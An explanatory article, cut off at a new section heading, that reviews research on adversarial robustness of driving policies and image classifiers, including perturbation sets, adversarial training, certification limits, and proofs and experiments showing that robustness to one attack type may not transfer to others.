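# Driving policies and attacks of unknown kinds: does robustness to one adversary carry over to others?

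## Driving policies, their adversaries and the circular problem of certification

A driving policy is a learned function that turns sensor data, or a description of the surrounding traffic, into steering, braking and acceleration, or into a path for the vehicle to follow. Developers can harden a policy against a particular adversary, such as noise in the camera image or a car that cuts in, by training it on the worst situations that adversary can produce. It is much less clear whether this training helps against other kinds of adversary. The uncertainty matters most to the people who must certify a vehicle before it goes on the road, because nobody can list in advance every way someone might make it fail.

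### A policy that follows the car in front

*ARC* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2021) studies a very simple driving policy, which keeps a car (the ego vehicle) at a safe distance behind another car on a highway. At each moment the policy receives three numbers from the ego vehicle's radar and inertial sensors: its own speed, its speed relative to the car in front, and the time headway, which is the gap divided by its own speed. (At 30 metres per second, a gap of 60 metres is a headway of two seconds.) The policy returns one number between −1 and 1, where negative values press the brake and positive values the gas pedal.

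A small neural network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons computes the one output number from the three inputs. Kuutti and colleagues recorded the default driver of a commercial simulator, which aims for a two-second headway, and trained the network until its pedal commands resembled that driver's.

This policy receives a distance and a speed that another component has computed from radar echoes, rather than a picture of the road. Engineers have traditionally built whole driving systems from separate modules like this. A perception module finds the cars and lanes, a prediction module estimates where the cars will go, a planner picks a path and a controller carries it out. An end-to-end policy joins these steps. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any system in which training optimises the whole mapping from driving inputs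 to a driving action or planned path. The inputs may be camera images, laser scans, maps or written instructions. Many current systems still keep internal maps of the scene and lists of objects, and they count as end-to-end because training shapes those parts around the final driving behaviour.

The two designs differ mainly in which inputs an adversary can corrupt, with three numbers exposed in the car-following policy and every pixel in a camera-fed one. Attacks on a separate perception system can still affect the planner. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri point out in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that perception outputs feed directly into planning and control with little human oversight, so an early error can grow as it passes through these stages. If a faked radar signal turns a gap of 20 metres into one of 80, the car-following policy will probably accelerate, as it learned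 to do when the gap is large.

### Adversaries by channel

An adversary is anything used to make the driving policy fail, such as a person, a search algorithm or another simulated car. Whether robustness to one adversary carries over to another depends on the channel through which each acts.

One way to attack a driving policy is through its sensor data. The attack in *Less is More* (2024) makes small changes to the policy's observations at a few critical moments to try to cause a collision. The attacker knows nothing about the policy's internals. A second learned policy uses the driving policy's observations and actions to determine when to attack and how to change the observations.

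An adversary can also change the objects in front of the sensor instead of the data. The standard example is stickers on a traffic sign. The right stickers may cause a vision model to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Unlike a direct change to the pixels, such an attack has to keep working as distance, angle and light change.

An adversary can also act through other road users. Song, Ozmen and colleagues built a tool that searches for manoeuvres by another car that look innocent to a bystander but make the victim vehicle break safety rules, for instance by hitting a pedestrian. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward*, describe a simpler case in which a car ahead slows slightly and the policy under test changes lane and crashes when it should have braked.

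Finally, an adversary can interfere with the ego vehicle's own controls. For example, the policy might command hard braking at −0.8 while the brakes receive −0.3. One way to cause such a mismatch is to inject false messages into the car's internal network, which Lopez Pellicer and colleagues list among the established attacks on vehicles.

These channels cause harm in different ways. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, note that a corrupted observation does not change the real situation and causes harm only if the policy acts on it. A change to how the world responds alters everything that follows, regardless of how the policy interprets the situation. This is one reason to doubt that a defence against one will work against the other.

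### Perturbation sets, robust error and adversarial training

If the lead car may do anything at all, no follower can avoid hitting it. Every proof, training run and test must therefore limit the adversary to a perturbation set, the exact set of changes it may make. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses such a set to define the adversary's power mathematically. For images, a common choice is to let each pixel change by at most a small amount ε. This is an ℓ∞ bound, one of a family of size limits written ℓp.

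For the car-following policy, Kuutti and colleagues restricted the hostile lead car to speeds between 12 and 30 metres per second and accelerations between −6 and 2 metres per second squared. Within those limits an attentive follower can avoid every collision, so any crash is the policy's fault. Liu and colleagues used penalties rather than fixed limits for the same purpose. Their hostile cars earn 10 points when the tested vehicle crashes and lose 10.5 for any lane change or any acceleration beyond a threshold, so they lose points overall if they make even one such move to cause a crash.

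Robust error is the share of cases in which some change in the perturbation set makes the model fail. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define it as

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(f;S)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{r\in S}\ \ell\big(f(x+r),\,y\big)\right]$$

where *f* is the model, *x* an input, *y* the right answer and *r* a change from the set *S*. The loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The maximum means that a single successful change is enough to count the case as a failure, and the expectation averages over cases. To carry this over to the highway, let *x* be a starting situation, *r* the lead car's whole sequence of accelerations, and a collision the wrong answer. Suppose the policy crashes in 3 of 100 ordinary situations, but in 40 of the 100 some permitted pattern of braking would cause a crash. Its ordinary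 error is 3 per cent and its robust error is 40 per cent. Note that *S* sits inside the formula. A policy has no robust error as such, only a robust error for a given set.

Adversarial training tries to bring that number down. Schott and colleagues write it for policies as

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ J(\pi,\delta)$$

where π is the policy, δ a perturbation from the permitted set Δ, and *J* the expected cost, for example of collisions. One reads it from the inside out. Find the perturbation that hurts the current policy most, adjust the policy to reduce that harm, and repeat. In the highway study the adversary is a neural network that drives the lead car and learns by trial and error. Its reward is one divided by the follower's headway, capped at 100, so it earns 0.5 per step when the follower keeps two seconds away and 10 when the gap shrinks to a tenth of a second. The follower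 learns at the same time to keep that reward low. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) instead alternates between training the policy and training the adversary, on a left turn across traffic, so that the policy does not overfit to one fixed pattern of attack.

In practice, nobody computes the inner maximum exactly. A search finds bad cases but may miss the worst one. A hardened policy has therefore trained on only the part of the perturbation set that the search reached, so it may still fail even against the adversary used in training.

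### Tests, certificates and approvals

People use the word "certification" for quite different things, and the differences matter here.

A test runs the policy against particular adversaries and records what happens. For driving, closed-loop tests, in which the policy's actions change what it sees next, are more informative. Guan and colleagues warn that the easier alternative, comparing a planned path with a recorded human one, often fails to measure collision avoidance or recovery from the policy's own mistakes. Random testing is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of showing a failure. A deliberate search for the worst case is more likely to find one, but if it finds none, the policy may be sound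 or the search may have been poor. A test can therefore set a lower bound on robust error but cannot show that it is zero.

A certificate is a proof that a stated property holds for every change in a stated perturbation set. For vision, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) defines this as the model returning the right answer for every permitted version of an input, even if the attacker knows the defence completely. The result therefore does not depend on how well testers searched for attacks. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes that good results against known attacks may be a bad indicator for advanced and unseen ones, whereas a proof holds for a given set of attack conditions. Most such proofs concern a model's predictions, but Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to vehicle control in *Certified Robust Control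 under Adversarial Perturbations*.

An approval is an authority's decision that a vehicle may go on the road. The evidence for it can include tests, certificates and documents about how the developers worked. The usual engineering process ties each test to a written requirement. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* describes this process in ISO 26262, a functional-safety standard for road vehicles, and lists learning algorithms among five areas where autonomous vehicles are hard to fit into it. The car-following policy, for instance, was learned from recorded examples, and no document specifies what its network should do at a headway of 1.3 seconds on a wet road.

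### The circular argument

Anyone who wants a guarantee against unknown attacks now runs into a chicken-and-egg problem:

1. A guarantee of robustness needs a perturbation set, and it covers that set only.
2. The people who write down the set draw it from attacks they already know.
3. Attackers may do something outside the set.
4. So the guarantee fails to cover the unexpected attacks, which are the ones against which a guarantee would be worth most.

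The first premise is nearly true by definition. Carlini and colleagues treat the statement of what the attacker can do as part of the defence, because without it nobody could show that a claim of robustness is false. They conclude that an attack outside the stated limits may be useful to know about but does not break the defence. A driving policy's guarantee can therefore remain true even if such an attack makes the car crash.

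Making the set of disturbances enormous does not avoid the second premise. Schott and colleagues explain that a policy that must do equally well under every conceivable disturbance ends up choosing its actions at random, because no action is better than another across all those worlds. Somebody therefore has to select the disturbances, and selection relies on experience. Kuutti and colleagues, for example, sensibly took their speed range for the hostile lead car from an earlier study, in which that range had produced the most collisions.

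The third premise has met more resistance. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) presents the argument that adversarial inputs are carefully constructed and so will hardly ever occur in ordinary data, which makes a defence unnecessary where there is no adversary. Carlini and colleagues themselves remark that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. The objection is strong for pixel noise, which somebody has to craft, but much weaker for traffic. Liu and colleagues chose hostile cars over sensor noise because the resulting situations could arise from ordinary driving moves. An attacker can also leave the set by combining known attacks. Tramèr and Boneh show that mixing a little pixel noise with a small rotation can defeat a model more often than either one alone.

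Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion applies only to the guarantee, not to the vehicle. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, goes further and argues that research on such certificates is out of line with what security requires and may even harm security. But an attack that the certificate doesn't cover is one the policy has no defence against only if protection stops where the perturbation set stops. That could be false, because training against one adversary might also protect against others, an effect called transfer of robustness.

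Researchers disagree about whether robustness to one kind of attack carries over to others. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* claims that its training method gives high resistance to a wide range of attacks. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that robustness to small bounded changes is the foundation for other kinds of robustness. Tramèr and Boneh argue that defences built for one type of change typically offer no guarantee against others and sometimes make them more effective. They also prove, for a simple classification task, that robustness to one type can exclude robustness to another. Carlini and colleagues take a position in between, which seems the safest starting point. They hold that a model that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too, but that withstanding small changes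 doesn't show that a model can withstand anything else. On that view, robustness to small bounded changes is necessary for certification but not sufficient.

### From new strategies to attacks nobody has imagined

How far protection transfers depends on how far the new attack lies from the old one. It helps to think of a ladder.

| Rung | What has changed since the hardening | Example for the car-following policy |
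|---|---|---|
| New strategy | The adversary's behaviour; its kind and training method are the same | A freshly trained lead car finds an unfamiliar rhythm of braking |
| New generator | The algorithm that produces the adversaries; their kind is the same | Two hostile cars, trained together by another method, surround the ego vehicle |
| New kind | The channel through which the adversary acts | False radar distances reach a policy hardened only against lead cars |
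| Unimagined kind | Nobody can say | None available |

To test for new strategies, Kuutti and colleagues trained five new lead-car adversaries against their hardened policy, each for 2,500 episodes, and counted the collisions. This test is demanding because the new adversaries learn against the finished policy and can search for whatever weaknesses remain. Kuutti and colleagues note that in previous work by Gleave and others, new adversaries still found weaknesses in policies that had already learned to counter an earlier adversary.

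The teams of hostile cars that Liu and colleagues trained would serve as a new generator of attacks on the car-following policy. Like the policy's old adversary, they attack by driving, but they come from a different learning algorithm and can cooperate. To create a new kind of attack, a researcher would corrupt the radar readings or the pedal commands instead of changing how the lead car drives.

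Researchers can run all of these tests directly, because in each case somebody can describe the adversary and build it. Even a new kind only has to be new to the policy. A researcher can keep false radar readings, for example, out of the training and the earlier tests, then introduce them at the end. Researchers cannot do this with a kind that nobody has imagined. VentureBeat's *Automakers must decide how much uncertainty is acceptable for autonomous vehicles* (2018) made the general point that companies cannot simulate "unknown unknowns" because nobody could foresee what to simulate. Once someone foresees such an attack and builds it, it becomes a new kind, and the test results are evidence about that kind. Researchers can only extrapolate to the remaining unimagined kinds from the kinds they have held back on purpose, all of which are attacks that people have already thought of.

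## Proofs that robustness to one perturbation can exclude another

Tramèr and Boneh prove that robustness to one type of attack can exclude robustness to another, using little more than the normal distribution. Following the proof step by step makes it easier to judge whether a similar result holds for driving policies.

### Measuring the size of a change

Suppose each pixel of an image has a brightness between 0 and 1, and an attacker adds a change $r_i$ to pixel number $i$. There are three common ways to measure the whole change:

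$$\|r\|_\infty=\max_i |r_i|,\qquad \|r\|_1=\sum_i |r_i|,\qquad \|r\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

MNIST is a standard set of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, an attacker can make every pixel up to 0.3 lighter or darker, which can put a grey haze over the whole image. With an ℓ1 budget of 10, the attacker can turn ten pixels from black to white but can't change any others. Neither budget contains the other, because the haze has an ℓ1 size of about 235, far more than 10, and a single flipped pixel has an ℓ∞ size of 1, more than 0.3. An ℓ2 budget of 2 lies in between, since it allows four flipped pixels or a change of about 0.07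 to every pixel. Tramèr and Boneh used these budgets in their MNIST experiments.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

The proof uses an artificial task that Tsipras and colleagues had introduced earlier. A fair coin picks the right answer $y$, which is +1 or −1. The classifier doesn't see $y$. It sees one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,\,1)$$

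Each weak feature is a random number with standard deviation 1 and mean η$y$, where $y$ is the correct label (+1 or −1) and η is small. Tramèr and Boneh set η = α/√d, where α is a constant and d is the number of features, so η shrinks as features are added. With η = 0.2, the sign of one weak feature matches $y$ only about 58 per cent of the time, but adding up a hundred of them gives a very good classifier.

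Their first theorem concerns an ℓ∞ attacker with budget 2η and an ℓ1 attacker with budget 2. For every classifier *f*,

$$\tfrac12\Big[\mathcal R_{\text{adv}}(f;S_\infty)+\mathcal R_{\text{adv}}(f;S_1)\Big]\ \ge\ \tfrac12$$

A classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1 already achieves one half, so no classifier does better than this one on average over the two attacks. Tramèr and Boneh call such a pair mutually exclusive perturbations. The bound also applies to an attacker who picks the more damaging attack for each input, because that attacker does at least as much harm as the average of the two.

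### A worked example

The following numbers are calculated from the model above, not measured in an experiment. Suppose there are *d* = 100 weak features with η = 0.2, and the strong feature is right with probability *p*₀ = 0.95. The ℓ∞ budget is then 2η = 0.4 and the ℓ1 budget is 2.

The first classifier uses only the strong feature and predicts the sign of $x_0$. Its accuracy is 95 per cent without an attack. The ℓ∞ attacker can move $x_0$ by at most 0.4, say from 1 to 0.6, which never changes its sign, so accuracy stays at 95 per cent. The ℓ1 attacker can use its whole budget of 2 on $x_0$ and move it from 1 to −1. It does this to every input the classifier gets right and leaves the others alone, so accuracy falls to 0 per cent. The average robust error is (5 + 100)/2 = 52.5 per cent.

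A classifier that ignores $x_0$ and adds up the weak features has the opposite weakness. When $y$ is +1, the sum is normally distributed with mean 100 × 0.2 = 20 and standard deviation √100 = 10, so it is positive 97.7 per cent of the time. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can lower the sum by at most 2, which reduces the mean to 18 and accuracy to 96.4 per cent. The ℓ∞ attacker can lower all hundred features by 0.4 at once, which reduces the mean by 40 to −20 and accuracy to 2.3 per cent. The average robust error over the two attacks is (3.6 + 97.7)/2, or about 50.7 per cent.

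| Classifier | Accuracy with no attack | Under ℓ∞ budget 0.4 | Under ℓ1 budget 2 | Average robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% | 52.5% |
| Sign of the summed weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 96.4% | 50.7% |

Both averages exceed one half, as the theorem requires. The ℓ∞ attack also makes a fairly small change to each weak feature, shifting it by 0.4 when its standard deviation is 1. With 10,000 weak features and the same α, shifting each by 0.04 would have the same effect.

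### Why no cleverer classifier escapes

The proof constructs two situations that look identical but have opposite right answers, so even a classifier that uses both kinds of feature cannot do better.

If an example's answer is +1 and the ℓ∞ attacker lowers every weak feature by 2η, the weak features have mean −η, as if the answer were −1, while the strong feature still indicates +1 in 95 per cent of cases. If the answer is −1 and the ℓ1 attacker reverses the sign of $x_0$, a change of exactly 2 in ℓ1 norm, the strong feature indicates +1 in 95 per cent of cases, while the weak features still have mean −η.

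The two attacked examples follow the same probability distribution. Any classifier must therefore answer +1 equally often on both, and each correct answer on one is a wrong answer on the other. The same holds with the signs reversed. Writing $r_\infty$ and $r_1$ for these two fixed attacks, Tramèr and Boneh get

$$\Pr[f(x+r_\infty)=y]+\Pr[f(x+r_1)=y]=1$$

for every *f*. In the worked example, the fixed attacks leave the strong-feature classifier with accuracies of 95 and 5 per cent, and the weak-feature classifier with 2.3 and 97.7. The errors in the table are slightly worse than this because a real attacker adapts. The attacker doesn't "correct" answers that were already wrong, and doesn't waste the ℓ1 budget on a strong feature that the classifier ignores.

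This argument holds regardless of training. More data, a larger network or a better search for attacks would not help, because the attacked inputs no longer contain the information needed to distinguish the two cases.

But the argument depends on the budgets being large enough to reverse the evidence completely. Tramèr and Boneh give a case where they are not, with the ℓ∞ budget cut from 2η to 1.5η, the ℓ1 budget raised from 2 to 3, and at least 200 weak features. They consider a classifier that adds the sign of $x_0$, suitably weighted, to the sum of the weak features, and put its robust error at no more than 35 per cent, even if the attacker can choose either attack. Using only the sign of $x_0$ limits the damage the ℓ1 attacker can do by changing $x_0$, and the rest of the ℓ1 budget has little effect on the weak features. It is therefore a bit misleading to say that ℓ∞ and ℓ1 robustness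 exclude each other without specifying the budgets and the data.

### Rotations and translations

Small rotations and shifts of an image are a different sort of attack because they move information around without adding any. Tramèr and Boneh study them by arranging the features of the same task on a grid. The weak features all have the same distribution, so shuffling them doesn't change their statistics. A rotation or shift therefore helps the attacker only by moving the strong feature, and the attacker's budget is the number *N* of places where that feature can end up. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 places.

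A classifier can withstand this attack by ignoring all *N* places and adding up the weak features elsewhere, but ℓ∞ noise defeats it. A classifier that relies on the strong feature can withstand the noise, but a small shift hides that feature among the others. Their second theorem states that, for every classifier, the average robust error over the two attacks is at least ½ minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*.

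The proof follows the same plan with one extra step. It also adds random scatter to the strong feature, which makes the feature harder to recognise. Once an attacker has swapped the strong feature with a randomly chosen neighbour, the result is hard to distinguish from an input that never had a strong feature, whether the feature was right or wrong. The attacker can therefore again make an input with a correct strong feature look nearly identical to one with an incorrect strong feature.

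The exclusion isn't total, because they are only nearly identical. For 49 positions, at least 200 weak features and α = 2, one classifier has less than 10 per cent error under the noise and another has less than 10 per cent under the shifts. Tramèr and Boneh estimate by simulation that any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5 per cent.

### Attacks that mix two kinds

So far the attacker has chosen one kind of change per input. Tramèr and Boneh also study what they call affine attacks, in which the attacker uses a fraction β of the budget on one kind of change and 1 − β on the other.

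An attacker gains nothing by splitting effort between two ℓp budgets against a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum and reports its sign. If one change lowers the sum by 4 and another lowers it by 6, a half-and-half mixture lowers it by 5, which is less than the better attack alone. Robustness to each ℓp budget separately therefore covers every mixture. *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) uses the same geometry to show that a linear classifier with guarantees for an ℓ1 and an ℓ∞ budget is also safe against every change in the convex hull of the two sets, and calculates exactly how large a change in any other ℓp norm this covers. For small colour images, *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that an ℓ1 budget of 12 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 together guarantee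 a linear classifier against ℓ2 changes of up to about 0.62, more than the usual test budget of 0.5. It calls the same effect "at least plausible" for ordinary neural networks, which are only piecewise linear.

Non-linear models can lose this protection. In the case above with the smaller ℓ∞ budget, a classifier could keep its error to about a third against either attack alone. An attacker who combines two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget with one third of the ℓ1 budget can set the strong feature to zero and remove every weak feature's correlation with the label. The input then carries no information about the label, so no classifier can do better than random guessing.

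Combining noise with a rotation or translation can make an attack stronger than either alone, even against a linear classifier. Moving the strong feature to a nearby position uses only a little of the movement budget, and the attacker can still add plenty of noise. Tramèr and Boneh prove that mixing the two strictly increases the robust error whenever the classifier gives the strong feature the largest weight and all weights are positive. They saw the same pattern in neural networks. On MNIST, a model trained against both noise and rotations got 83.8 per cent right when the attacker had to choose one, and 62.6 per cent when the attacker could mix them. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, accuracy dropped from 65.7 to 56.0 per cent. Mixing ℓ∞ with ℓ1 noise on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by only about three points.

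Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, object that an attacker has no reason to split a budget between perturbations. An attacker can rotate an image and then add the full amount of noise without people seeing the difference. On nearly the same artificial task, they prove that no linear classifier exceeds 50 per cent accuracy against this attacker when the strong feature can move to an eighth of the positions. Without an attack, a linear classifier can exceed 99 per cent. They don't extend the proof to deep networks, which they think may do better.

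Their experiments suggest that this is partly right. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 using, for each image, whichever of the two attacks hurt it more. It got 49.9 per cent right when their strongest attack could use either noise or a rotation, and 14.3 per cent when the attack used both. They trained another network on noise, rotations and combinations of the two, alternating at random, and it scored 49.2 per cent and 35.3 per cent on the same two tests. A tester who tried each attack only separately would have rated the two networks about equally. A network can evidently learn to resist many combinations, so much of the first network's weakness came from leaving them out of its training.

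### The cost on real images

An artificial task can show that a conflict is possible. To find out how much of it appears with real images, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against several attacks at once, using two schemes. The "max" scheme applies every attack to each training image and trains on the most harmful version. The "avg" scheme trains on all the attacked versions together. Both schemes take time proportional to the number of attacks.

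A single model trained against several attacks can be compared with specialists, each trained against one. If there were no conflict, the single model could at best match each specialist on its own attack, and its accuracy when the adversary could choose the attack would be that of the weakest specialist. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise, this ideal was 66.2 per cent and the "max" model reached 61.1. On MNIST with ℓ∞ noise and rotations, the ideal was 91.4 and the "max" model reached 83.8. Robustness to several attacks usually added 5 to 10 points of error.

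That is a much smaller conflict than in the theorem, where a model facing both attacks does no better than guessing. It may also have a different cause. The CIFAR-10 models fitted their training images perfectly and fell short only on new images, whereas the theorem's limit would remain even with infinite data. The models also withstood either every attack or none on most images. If they had to give up one kind of robustness to get another, they would probably resist only one kind of attack on many images.

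MNIST with all three norms was the bad case. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test images that each of Tramèr and Boneh's models classified correctly. An image counts as wrong if any attack in that column succeeded.

| Trained against | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ1 attacks | ℓ2 attacks | Any of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| ℓ1 only | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 only | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
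| All three, "avg" | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 49.9 |
| All three, "max" | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

The ideal, estimated from the specialist models, was 71.8 per cent, but the best combined model reached only 52.4 per cent. This was surprising because handwritten digits are among the easiest images to classify.

### Gradient masking

Part of the explanation is that the models had learned to make attacks hard to find without making them impossible. Most attacks on a neural network use its gradient, which shows whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would increase the error. The attack takes a small step in the most harmful direction, brings the total change back within the permitted size if it has exceeded it, and repeats. Gradient masking occurs when the gradient gives no useful direction even though a harmful change exists. The attack then fails, and the model appears robust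 when it is not.

Tramèr and Boneh traced the masking to the first layer of the network trained against ℓ∞ noise. Some of its filters output zero until a pixel's brightness exceeds 0.3, then rise with the brightness. Most MNIST pixels are black background, with brightness 0. Noise of up to 0.3 can't switch the filters on at these pixels, so the filters defend well against the noise used in training. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can raise a few pixels well past 0.3 and switch the filters on. But an attack that follows the gradient starts at brightness 0, where a tiny change has no effect on these filters, so it can't use the gradient to find which pixels to raise.

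The gradient-based test could therefore be badly wrong about transfer. Under the standard gradient attack in the ℓ2 norm, the ℓ∞-trained network got 78.1 per cent right and the ℓ2-trained network got 74.7 per cent, which suggested that ℓ∞ training protects against ℓ2 attacks better than ℓ2 training does. Tramèr and Boneh then used the Boundary Attack, which ignores gradients and checks only whether the network's answer changes. Under this attack, the ℓ∞-trained network got 14.0 per cent right and the ℓ2-trained network got 81.7 per cent.

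The models trained against all three norms learned to do the same thing. Against the "max" model, the standard ℓ2 gradient attack left 75.7 per cent of answers correct and the Boundary Attack left 59.7. The figure of 52.4 per cent counts every attack, with and without gradients. A search for dangerous traffic situations could fail for a similar reason if small changes to another car's behaviour did not change the score that guides the search.

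Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, found the same masking and managed to reduce it. The "max" and "avg" schemes search for ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks separately. Their method runs one search that tries a step of each kind at every stage and keeps the most harmful. The resulting MNIST model had fewer threshold filters and got 58.4 per cent right against all attacks, compared with 42.1 for "max" and 34.9 for "avg" in their own reruns. (Those reruns are lower than Tramèr and Boneh's figures, with a different set of attacks.)

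Their results on CIFAR-10 are more encouraging. The combined model classified 48.0 per cent of images correctly under ℓ∞ attacks, against 50.7 for the ℓ∞ specialist. Under ℓ2 attacks it reached 64.3 per cent, higher than the ℓ2 specialist's 61.6. At least some of the loss of accuracy that Tramèr and Boneh measured therefore came from the training method. On MNIST, the combined model was still far less accurate than the specialist under ℓ∞ attacks, at 62.7 per cent against 90.3.

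### Later theory

Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, extend the conflict to a new pair, small pixel noise and changes of colour. Their argument again uses the gradient *g* of the model's error with respect to the image. Noise of a small size ε raises the error by roughly ε times the length of *g*, so a model that resists noise needs a short gradient. A model that resists colour changes needs a gradient with no component in the directions that correspond to shifts of colour. But the model also has to respond to whatever distinguishes the classes. Xie and colleagues represent this by a direction *u* along which the gradient must have at least a certain strength *C*. The shortest gradient that satisfies this has length

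$$\frac{C}{\|u\|_p}\ \text{ in general, and at least }\ \frac{C}{\operatorname{dist}_p(u,V_c)}\ \text{ if it must ignore colour,}$$

where $V_c$ is the set of colour directions and dist is the distance from *u* to that set. (The length of *g* is measured in the norm that pairs with ℓp.) If *u* lies partly along the colour directions, the distance is less than the length of *u* and the gradient has to be longer. Ignoring colour then makes the model more sensitive to noise.

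The increase in minimum length depends on the angle between *u* and the colour directions. By simple arithmetic for the ℓ2 norm, the minimum length doubles at 30 degrees but rises by only about 1.5 per cent at 80 degrees. The theorem therefore proves a trade-off, which may be tiny, but doesn't prove that one kind of robustness excludes the other. It also holds only in the limit of very small changes and for norms strictly between ℓ1 and ℓ∞, so it doesn't cover the ℓ∞ noise used in the experiments.

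Those experiments do show a large conflict. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs with a hundred classes, the training method from *RAMP* (2024) kept 25.5 per cent accuracy under ℓ∞ noise, as good as a specialist, but only 2.9 per cent under a colour attack. Another method kept 30.3 per cent under the colour attack but 4.7 per cent under noise. Xie and colleagues' own network first predicts the type of attack from the pattern of fine and coarse detail in the image, then processes the image with layers reserved for that type. It reached 13.6 per cent under noise and 37.4 per cent under the colour attack. This is better balanced, but its accuracy under noise is still about half the specialist's.

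Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, had already given a theoretical argument for this kind of sorting. They show on a toy task that different kinds of attack produce distinguishable inputs, so a classifier can identify the attack and pass the image to the model specialised for that attack. An attacker then has to fool both stages, and changes that help fool one tend to make the other harder to fool. They report a gain of more than 5 per cent over earlier defences when the attacker can choose among three norms.

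This doesn't contradict Tramèr and Boneh's first theorem, which covers every classifier, including one built in two stages. With the theorem's perturbation budgets, class +1 inputs under the ℓ∞ attack have the same distribution as class −1 inputs under the ℓ1 attack, so no sorter can separate them. The result of Maini, Chen and colleagues suggests that practical attacks are often easier to recognise than the ones in the proof. Tramèr and Boneh noted something similar in their CIFAR-10 experiments, where rotation left black corners that a simple detector could have spotted. But a sorter can only choose from its list of specialists, and none of them is meant for an attack of an unlisted kind.

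Separate theoretical work examines whether a learner needs a written description of the perturbation set. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) replaces the description with an attack oracle, a procedure that receives a model and finds inputs on which a permitted change makes it fail. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) shows that a perfect oracle is enough to learn robustly for a broad family of models. Nobody then has to write the set down, but the oracle must already be able to find every attack in it. With an imperfect oracle, the guarantee covers only the particular attacker that the oracle represents, and according to the thesis, a different attack might easily defeat the resulting model.

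Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, consider a learner that knows only that the true perturbation set belongs to some family of sets. They show that for certain families the learner can succeed with only this knowledge and without querying an attacker, provided that the model may sometimes decline to answer. Declining does little harm in image classification, but it isn't possible for a car on a highway, because whatever the car does next, including stopping, is an answer.

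### From labels to steering and braking

The artificial task is far simpler than classifying real images, and Tramèr and Boneh say it does not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They hypothesize that current models may rely on superficial statistics that resemble the task's weak features. Even if they are right about images, driving differs from the task in ways that affect the proof.

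The closest parallel is a car with two sensors. Suppose the radar indicates a gap of 80 metres and the camera system a gap of 20. Someone may have faked the radar signal, in which case the true gap is 20, or tampered with the camera image, in which case it is 80. If the data are identical in both cases, the policy must do the same thing, just as the classifier must give the same answer to both attacked examples.

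In the theorem, however, all wrong answers count equally. On the road, braking for a gap that is really 80 metres is usually a much smaller mistake than accelerating into one that is really 20 metres. A policy that slows down whenever its sensors disagree could therefore avoid the collision in both cases. But it would sometimes brake unnecessarily, which risks being hit from behind, and an attacker could provoke this braking. Unlike the classifier in the proof, which sees one input and answers once, the policy also gets new readings a moment later, and these may show which sensor is wrong.

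Attacks through traffic fit the theorem even less well. The proof assumes that the attacker changes what the policy observes but not the correct response. A hostile lead car that brakes hard changes the real situation and therefore the correct response. A policy could learn to brake earlier for such cars without losing any of the information it needs to cope with noisy radar. These theorems don't rule out a car-following policy that withstands both hostile lead cars and false distances, but they also don't imply that training against the lead cars would produce one.

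## Experiments on image classifiers: what carries over to unseen attacks

Tramèr and Boneh's theorems show that robustness to one attack can rule out robustness to another, but they don't show how often this happens in networks that classify real photographs. To find out, researchers train a classifier to resist one attack, then test it on attacks it wasn't trained on.

### Ten attacks and 87 hardened models

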